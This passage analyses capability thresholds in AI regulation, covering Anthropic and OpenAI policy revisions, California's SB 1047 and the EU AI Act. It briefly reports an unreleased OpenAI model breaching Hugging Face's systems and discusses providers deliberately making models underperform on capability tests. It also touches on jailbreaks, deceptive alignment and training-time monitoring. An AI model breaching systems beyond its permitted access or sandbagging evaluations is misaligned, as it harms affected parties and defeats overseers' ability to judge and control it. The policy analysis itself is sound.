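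Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", so the company's uncertainty left it with a weak case for joint action. Governments had moved slowly. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and a RAND report on protecting models from theft had described its highest security level as not currently possible. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

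All of this may be right, but the change came before Anthropic had to act on its hardest commitments. A promise to pause matters most when the necessary safeguards are too expensive or too difficult to build, and Anthropic gave that difficulty as a reason for withdrawing the promise. The company replied that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have been less honest.

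Two narrower commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies if a competitor that cannot make this argument is close behind, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

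OpenAI had already made its safeguards partly dependent on its rivals. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

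Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the rewrite and others were concerned about it. It also noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The old and new ratings are not directly comparable, because OpenAI rated a model's risk after safeguards under the 2023 text, whereas under the 2025 text it rates capability first and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A model rated High in 2025 might therefore have counted as medium under the older method. The clause about rivals more clearly loosens the rules, because it allows OpenAI to weaken its precautions even though its own model is no less dangerous.

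Such a clause makes some sense in a voluntary policy, because one company's restraint may do little good if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. In a statute, it would make one firm's legal duty depend on another firm's conduct. A regulator would have to establish what the rival's model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which of its own scenarios applies. The clause is much less necessary in a law that binds every developer, at least within the country that passes it.

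### Changing the rules as models approach them

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its security standard for AI Safety Level 3. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

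Anthropic explained that it was worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. This argument is reasonable, but a company that found it couldn't meet the old standard would also have had a strong reason to make the same change, and outsiders cannot tell from the text alone which explanation is true.

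OpenAI's rules became stricter under similar pressure. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework. It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, was still on hold.

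OpenAI also required automated monitoring whenever it trained or tested a model "of Sol capability or higher" with tools. Sol is one of its earlier models. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then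 to release. Anyone who wanted to copy OpenAI's current rules into a bill would have to piece them together from an April 2025 framework and several later posts, one of which measures capability by comparison with a product.

Google DeepMind has revised its framework mostly by adding risks. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The second addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and the third added manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance.

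In April 2026 Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework, adding a further set of capability levels in some areas and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall but says the governance section is thin and relies too much on internal judgement. It also notes that this was the only version the company published without a press release.

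### Copying, incorporating or penalising

If California had copied Anthropic's 2023 policy into a statute, developers would have had to run rushed tests every three months and maintain a safety buffer that they could not calculate. The statute would also have required stricter safeguards for models able to copy themselves and keep running without human help, at a level of ability that Anthropic decided thirteen months later did not need them. Every other developer would have had to follow rules that a competitor had written for its own models. Legislatures can amend statutes, but seldom within the five weeks that Anthropic took to clear up the ambiguity in its February 2026 threshold.

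A statute can instead incorporate a document by reference, which gives the document legal force without repeating it. Many building laws do this with technical codes, which a builder cannot amend alone. If the statute names a particular version, the text stays fixed, as it would if the legislature had copied it. If it refers to whatever version is current, the company can change its legal duty by a vote of its board. Under such a law, Anthropic's footnote would have ended a legal duty to guard against certain insiders, and the company's February 2026 rewrite would have turned a legal duty to pause into a recommendation.

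Drafters could limit a company's power to revise its own thresholds by holding each model to the policy in force when its training began, or by requiring a regulator's consent before the company weakens its policy. The first rule would stop a company from changing the rules for a model that is nearly finished, but the company could still change them before training starts. The second would require a regulator with considerable expertise to decide what counts as weakening. For example, it is not obvious whether Anthropic's July clarification about AI research lowered its standards or only explained them.

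California's SB 53 holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, so its penalties could encourage them to make vague promises. A regulator could prove that Anthropic's 2024 tests were three days late, because Anthropic's policy at the time set a deadline, but would struggle to prove that a company had failed to make a "strong argument" for safety. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a client to promise arguments and leave out deadlines.

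Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic handles statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance in May and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document has risk tiers for four dangers, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and this list differs from the one in the Preparedness Framework. Separating the documents may protect the companies from legal penalties for breaking their more ambitious promises, or it may be a convenient way to satisfy laws that define risk differently. Neither company has given avoiding penalties as its reason.

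The best defence of company thresholds is that companies can improve them by revising them while the science is young. Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the threshold that now gets the most attention from the company and its reviewers. OpenAI found that its 2025 rules were not enough for Astra and added to them within weeks. If a legislature had written either text into law early, these improvements would have come more slowly, or companies might have been content to do only what the law required.

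Anthropic also publishes a log of its changes, so anyone can see when it narrowed its security standard. METR could dispute the company's view of its July models partly because the threshold was public. But METR also relied on extensive non-public data that Anthropic had chosen to share, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. Members of the public can compare two versions of a threshold, but without such data they cannot tell whether a model has crossed either.

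Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and which of those cases are good enough. That would prevent a company from judging its own compliance, but legislators would still have to find people who are independent of the companies and know enough to disagree with them.

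## California's SB 1047: a capability test written in, then taken out

In 2024 California legislators tried to write a capability threshold into law and to create a state office that would receive companies' findings. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill, SB 1047, on February 7. Legislators removed the capability threshold in June, and some of their reasons are on record. Both houses passed a heavily amended version of the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

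### The February text

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, so a company that trained an equally able model with less computation would still have had to comply.

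A covered model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of several listed harms, and if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The list included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity. This capability threshold was based on uplift compared with a world without covered models, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's covered model gave the same help.

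Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer could make the determination if it expected the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than some model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer that made the determination would certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division.

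A developer unable to make the determination could still train the model, but it first needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations.

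The duties applied unless the developer could rule out the danger. Anthropic later put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 under a similar rule. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, includes Wiener's explanation of why the bill combined compute with testing. A model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, but its performance on any single task is harder to predict. Existing models showed warning signs, and without tests nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in much larger ones. Developers would use compute to decide when to start testing, and the test results would help decide which duties applied.

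### Benchmarks that nobody had named

The similar-performance clause was the first capability clause to be removed. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what it meant in practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee supported the bill's aims but agreed that the definition was unclear, and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as commonly used. Wiener promised to clarify which models the bill would cover in future.

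The clause was in the April 16 version but was gone by June 5. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists amendments on April 30, May 16 and June 5, so one of those three must have removed it. Neither the April analysis nor the next one, in June, gives a reason. The most likely explanation is the complaint about clarity, but this is an inference.

By June 5, the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices. In its June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited this limit as evidence that the requirements were not onerous. Wiener had already answered worries about innovation by saying the bill would affect only a handful of developers, whose models cost over $100 million.

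Both changes narrowed the bill's coverage. The deleted February clause would have covered more models as training methods improved, and the cost floor would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. A model that used 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $90 million to train would have been covered in April but not in June.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but told the Senate committee that the $500 million damage threshold would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It wanted the threshold removed for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a copy of a power company's network, but the damage from a real attack would depend on which company it hit and how quickly engineers restored the power.

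### Certifying that an ability is absent

One successful demonstration proves that a model has a capability, but proving that it lacks one is much harder because test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do. Even 300 failures in a row don't rule out a capability, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will fail that many times in a row about one time in twenty.

SB 1047 made the task even harder by counting capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate them. Modifications included further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. A company can control most of these if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it lets people download it. In that case, the company would have been certifying something about versions that other people had not yet made.

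The Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would impede the release of open models, and that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, objected that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm by third parties, "and many inconceivable ones". The June list of registered opponents consists mostly of trade associations and names no AI developer, investor or academic. OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill that summer, and Li argued that it would hold back open models. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reflects the industry's general position by September, but the AI company Elicit and the investment firm Mythos Ventures registered their support, and the AI researchers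 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill.

Supporters answered that the bill required a reasonable judgement, not proof. By the April hearing, the bill treated a developer that had cleared its model through an honest mistake as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. This protection did not cover a developer that had ignored a foreseeable risk, such as one that another company had already found in a comparable model. Supporters also pointed out that seven leading companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models before release. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* assured developers that they could still release open models if they ran safety tests and reasonably determined that a model lacked the specified capabilities.

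These answers deal fairly well with the fear of punishment for an honest mistake, but less well with modified models, as the Assembly committee's figures suggest. According to leaked specifications, which the committee thought roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples of fine-tuning (extra training on new data). The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the number used to train GPT-4.

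Yet under the committee's own amendments, the original developer would remain responsible for a modified copy until someone fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under any fine-tuning below that limit, but it kept the figure and let the Frontier Model Division change it starting in 2027.

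### Why the exemption went in June

The most damaging objection concerned timing. The Chamber of Commerce described a catch-22 in which developers had to clear a model before training it, but had to test the model before they could clear it. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that this misread the bill. Before training, a developer only had to determine whether it could clear the model, and if it could not, it could still train the model with the required safeguards. The committee thought most developers would probably be unable to clear their models at that stage. If so, the capability threshold would have exempted few models before training, and the bill would have worked much like a plain compute threshold until then.

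Two weeks later, legislators made the determination optional. The April 16 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced "shall" with "may" and renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". The judiciary analysis predates this change and the June analysis does not discuss it, but the change looks like an attempt to answer the catch-22 objection. The same amendments shortened the list of guidance that developers had to follow, dropping standards bodies, whose inclusion the trade associations had called unclear.

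The Chamber of Commerce repeated its objection almost word for word in June, and this time it persuaded the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee agreed that requiring developers to assess a model before it existed put them in an impossible position. It added that the bill assumed advanced models were inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The committee's amendments removed the exemption, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the next version June 20.

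The catch-22 was a poor reason to abolish the whole exemption. By June, developers did not have to claim it before training and could still qualify by testing the finished model. Legislators could have deleted the determination made before training and kept the one made after it. The committee's other argument better explains the removal, because if every model above the compute line is risky, no test result should release a developer from its duties.

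The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout, saying this was simpler. The old definition of critical harm had only referred to the harms listed under hazardous capability. The committee narrowed the uplift comparison too, because the bill might not have covered a robot's stabbing spree if the robot's maker could have used a knife. The new text instead excluded harms caused by information that was already public. The committee admitted that this was imperfect, since the public information might itself have come from another advanced model.

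The June amendments also removed a plan for delegation. The earlier text had required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance by July 2026 on the benchmarks and technical thresholds for the exemption. The amendments instead required it to update the compute thresholds, taking into account how much compute had been used for models that seemed likely to cause critical harm. Evidence about capabilities could still affect the law, but only through changes to those thresholds.

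Abolishing the exemption made the bill stricter, so it was not a clear victory for lobbyists, even though the committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce when it explained the change. Developers with large but harmless models could no longer claim an exemption, and *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this regrettable because it raised costs without improving safety. The same amendments made outside audits mandatory from 2028 and turned a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models into a clear prohibition, neither of which the trade associations had asked for.

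### What the final bill contained

The main versions compare as follows:

| Version | Models covered | How capability or risk mattered |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Developer had to determine whether it could rule out a hazardous capability |
| April 16 | Much the same, in more precise words | Developer could claim an exemption by ruling one out |
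| June 5 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Exemption required "reasonable assurance" that there was no hazardous capability |
| June 20 | The same, plus covered models that someone had heavily fine-tuned | No exemption; no release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
| Late August | The same, with a $10 million cost floor for fine-tuning | Duty to take reasonable care to avoid that risk |

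The standard of proof fell as the bill advanced. In February a developer had to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. By June it needed "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than practical certainty. The enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which went to Newsom, required "reasonable care". A July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still describes the older standard, so the change probably came with the amendments of August 19 or 22. Both committee analyses were written too early to explain it.

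Reasonable care is already familiar in California law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A court can ask what a careful developer would have done, and a developer that ran sound tests could meet the standard even if those tests missed a dangerous capability. Under the February rule, the parties would have argued about whether the tests justified ruling out that capability.

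The duty to report safety incidents was in the bill from the start, so it did not replace the capability test. It had the same 72-hour deadline that AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists in its summary. But the definition of an incident changed. In the February version, one kind of incident was the unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, so a developer would have needed to know whether its model had one. The final bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways, such as the theft of a model or a serious failure of its controls. An event could qualify without anyone being hurt, but someone still had to judge whether it had increased the risk.

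### What Newsom's veto asked for

By September the bill covered models based on their size and cost, and Newsom objected to this approach. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

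The warning about small models suggests a capability trigger, while the complaint about settings and data suggests a trigger based on use. These would cover different products. If a small model that anyone can download gives expert help with making viruses, a capability trigger would cover it, but a use trigger might not, because nobody has yet used the model anywhere sensitive. A program that decides who gets a mortgage would fall under a use trigger but not a capability trigger, because it makes important decisions with private data but cannot help anyone build a weapon. If a company uses a very large model only to sort its email, a use trigger would not apply, but a capability trigger might, depending on what else the model could do.

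Newsom did not choose between them. His phrase about actual risks fits a judged-risk trigger best, because an assessor would consider both what a model can do and where people use it. He also wanted any solution to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, which would require evidence before legislating but does not specify a trigger. The Assembly privacy committee later read his message in much the same way, writing in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of Wiener's next bill, that the governor had acknowledged the risks but emphasised the problem of acting on limited evidence.

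Restoring the February text would have met only some of Newsom's objections. That version would also not have covered a small model built for virology, because its similar-performance clause was based on general ability and its hazardous-capability test applied only to models the bill already covered. The exemption, which Newsom did not mention, would have helped with his complaint about basic functions, since the developer of a large but harmless model could have tested the model and avoided most of the duties.

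Newsom's two main criticisms closely resemble the trade associations'. In April the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had written that size was a bad guide to risk because smaller models could be more dangerous, and in June it objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the lobbying succeeded, because these were common arguments and Newsom could have reached them independently. He also accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of powerful companies and, in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, objected that Newsom had criticised the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far.

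In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which makes large developers publish capability thresholds of their own.

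## The EU AI Act: a capability test in law, applied through computing power

The European Union adopted its AI Act on June 13, 2024, a week before California legislators removed the exemption for harmless models from SB 1047. The Act contains a capability test, so it is the strongest counterexample to the idea that legislatures cannot enact one. The test determines which general-purpose models face the Act's strictest duties. It compares a model with its best rivals rather than measuring whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has so far applied the test to a model mainly by counting the operations used to train it.

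### Two routes into the strictest class

The EU AI Act regulates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The first way a model can qualify is by having "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 51, in the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, assessors must judge capabilities with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", but the Act doesn't name a benchmark or a score.

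EU laws begin with recitals, which give the legislators' reasons. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, training compute was one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act took effect, and people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. The legislators therefore called 10^25 an "initial threshold" and wanted the Commission to adjust it over time and add benchmarks.

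The other route is for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a concrete risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page.

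Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page, lists seven criteria for designation: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. The criterion on evaluations also covers a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model counts as having a high impact through its reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so the Commission could designate a model partly for its popularity.

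Neither route covers a model built only for virology, however dangerous, because both are limited to general-purpose models. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small, specialised models would apply to this part of the EU Act too.

A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated the model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the class.

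Article 51 of the Act directs the European Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It wrote in an FAQ that it might adjust the value of the threshold or introduce additional ones. SB 1047 originally gave a state office a similar task, but legislators removed it along with the exemption.

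### Comparing models with each other

If the legislators had described a fixed ability in 2024, most new models might have had it within two years. A comparison with the most advanced models never needs amending, because the standard rises as those models improve. It also spares legislators from deciding how much help with a weapon is too much, because testers only need to rank the models.

But a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. Suppose that in a few years 40 models can each guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model slightly behind the leaders could fall outside the Act's comparison with the most advanced models while being just as useful to a terrorist. The compute presumption partly makes up for this, because trailing models also cross its fixed threshold of 10^25 operations as they grow. Raising the threshold to keep the number of covered models small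 would remove some of that protection.

The wording also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced". If only the best model counts, the class might contain one or two. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on safety assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended using compute to identify the top 10 to 20 models. The Act also does not specify who records a model's capabilities, and companies often report their own benchmark results under different conditions.

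The Commission intends to compare a new model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which may come before training has begun. It would then be comparing a forecast for the new model with test results for existing models, which may no longer be the most advanced by the time the new one is finished.

### How the Commission reads the test

In July 2025 the European Commission explained its approach in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission wrote that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, and that it expects the level to change as capabilities increase.

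According to two footnotes, only compute can trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts a delegated act. The duty applies when training passes 10^25 operations or when someone modifies a high-impact model using more than a set amount of compute. Providers should estimate the total before the main training run and report it to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, whereas they could not report a model's general capability that way.

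If a developer used 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model that matched the leading ones, Article 51, read literally, would put the model in the strictest class as soon as it had high-impact capabilities. But the developer would have no duty to notify the Commission, and no official test to show that the stricter duties applied. The Commission could designate the model, but it would have to learn of it first.

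The European Commission met the same difficulty when it explained which models count as general-purpose. The Act requires such a model to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission decided that listing the tasks was not feasible and that the many companies affected needed a simple test. It therefore chose a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations just to transcribe speech exceeds it but isn't general-purpose. The Commission added that it might consider benchmarks in future.

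### What a provider must prove to escape

A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and must raise arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add other details, such as the model's architecture and training data. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider that used 8 × 10^25 operations will probably find the presumption harder to rebut than one that used 1.1 × 10^25.

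A provider cannot avoid the stricter duties by pointing to its model's safeguards. The European Commission reasons that a model with good protections still poses the risks they address, so the provider must keep assessing and reducing those risks. An appeal does not suspend the duties, which continue until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

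This resembles the exemption in SB 1047, but it is much easier to prove. A provider needs to show only that its model is weaker than the leading models, not that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe. Mediocre benchmark scores are reasonable evidence that a model is weaker. A provider that fails to show this also faces milder consequences, because it may still sell the model if it meets the extra duties.

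### A formula for general capability

The Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how the Commission might measure capability directly. In October 2025 it published six studies, on subjects including compute, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The most relevant is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), which does not represent the Commission's views.

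Their proposal relies on the fact that models which do well on one test of general ability usually do well on others. They took the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores accounting for the most variation between models. This gave each benchmark a weight:

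| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To get a model's total, testers write each score as a fraction from 0 to 1, multiply it by its weight, add up the results and subtract 5.25, which gives the average model in the sample a total of 0. A model with perfect scores would total 4.90. The authors used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which totaled 0.99, to illustrate where the legal threshold might go, but they left the choice of reference model to the regulator.

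Suppose a model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 55% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval. Its total is 1.15, which is over the line. If it scored 44% on GPQA-diamond instead, its total would be 0.96, which is under. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so the two scores differ by only 12 answers. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 50% on a test of that length extends about seven percentage points either way. A model close to the line would therefore raise the same doubts as a model close to a biological threshold.

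In other respects, this test is more practical than a biological one. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days, limits far below what Active Site's laboratory trial needed. They would also stop testing weak models early. In their example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Because the aim is to compare models, testers do not have to get the best possible performance from each one, as long as they treat them all alike.

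A provider could still deliberately make its model score low on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would hurt the provider's reputation, and they suggest banning training on the test questions and relying partly on whistleblowers to report violations. The reputation argument is fairly good for general benchmarks, which companies use to advertise their models. It would be much weaker for a test of how well a model helps with weapons, since no company loses customers over a low score there.

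The benchmarks also become saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. They thought HumanEval might have reached that point by May 2025 and expected MMLU-Pro to follow soon. They recommend replacing saturated benchmarks and updating the legal threshold every six months. A threshold left at GPT-4o's score would by now cover many models that are far from the most advanced.

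Frequent updates would keep the test accurate but make it harder to plan for. A company that began training a model in January could face different benchmarks and a different threshold by its release in the autumn. Publishing the test questions involves a similar trade-off, because providers need them to test their own models, but a model may have seen the answers during training. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep some questions secret, though a provider could not then check its full result in advance.

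None of the four benchmarks measures a particular danger. The formula would show that a model was among the leading models, and the provider would then have to test separately whether the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

### Risk tiers that providers define

Those separate tests come under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A provider that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must show this another way.

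The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to write a safety framework with its own "systemic risk tiers". The signatory must define the tiers by what a model can do, but may also consider other factors, such as how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

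These tiers are capability thresholds, and under the code they determine what a provider must do next. Providers must use them for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must allow a safety margin for weak testing, future improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. A provider that finds the risk unacceptable must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

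EU law therefore comes close to making providers adopt capability thresholds, but still lets them choose the level. A company could set its next tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The code makes this harder than it would be under a purely voluntary policy. The provider must justify its tiers, give the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and explain each later change in a log. It must also review the framework at least once a year after it releases a model. This lets officials see how a company has defined its tiers and question whether they meet the Act's requirements, though the code gives them no standard tier for comparison.

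The code requires measurable tiers, which fits poorly with Anthropic's move from preset tests to broader judgements. But it allows risk estimates in words as well as numbers, so a provider could probably meet much of it by combining tests with expert opinion.

The code's security rules also use a relative test and exempt a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is probably because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But the code does not specify how to determine that one model is less capable than another, and a model might be weaker overall yet better at biology.

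The drafters changed another comparison before the final version. Their third draft let providers avoid repeating the safety process for "safely derived models", such as a smaller copy of a model that had already passed. The new model had to score no higher than the original, within a negligible margin, on all the leading benchmarks of general capability. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to this condition and argued that meeting it in a majority of relevant benchmark categories should be enough.

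The final chapter instead refers to a "similarly safe or safer model", judged "with regard to the same systemic risk". A provider need not give outside evaluators access to a model that qualifies. Comparing models on each risk makes more sense than comparing only their general ability, because fine-tuning could make a model more dangerous in biology without raising its mathematics score. Companies' objections may have contributed to the change, but the two texts alone are not enough to establish that.

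### Who wants the line moved

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter warned in an accompanying statement that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based partly on capability. They also wanted regular reviews of the code, for example every two years, so that providers could plan ahead, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

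The industry submission agreed that the compute threshold was too low and asked for it to be raised to 10^26 operations. It called direct evaluation of capability the best metric, but argued that relying fully on benchmarks would not yet give companies legal certainty, because benchmarks saturate, are soon replaced and lack standard methods. It therefore proposed a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold.

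This is a fair account of the state of testing, but companies would choose an optional test only when it released their models from the stricter duties. Nobody would choose it for a model below the compute line, so it would miss small models with dangerous abilities. A compulsory test would catch those models as well as release others from the stricter duties.

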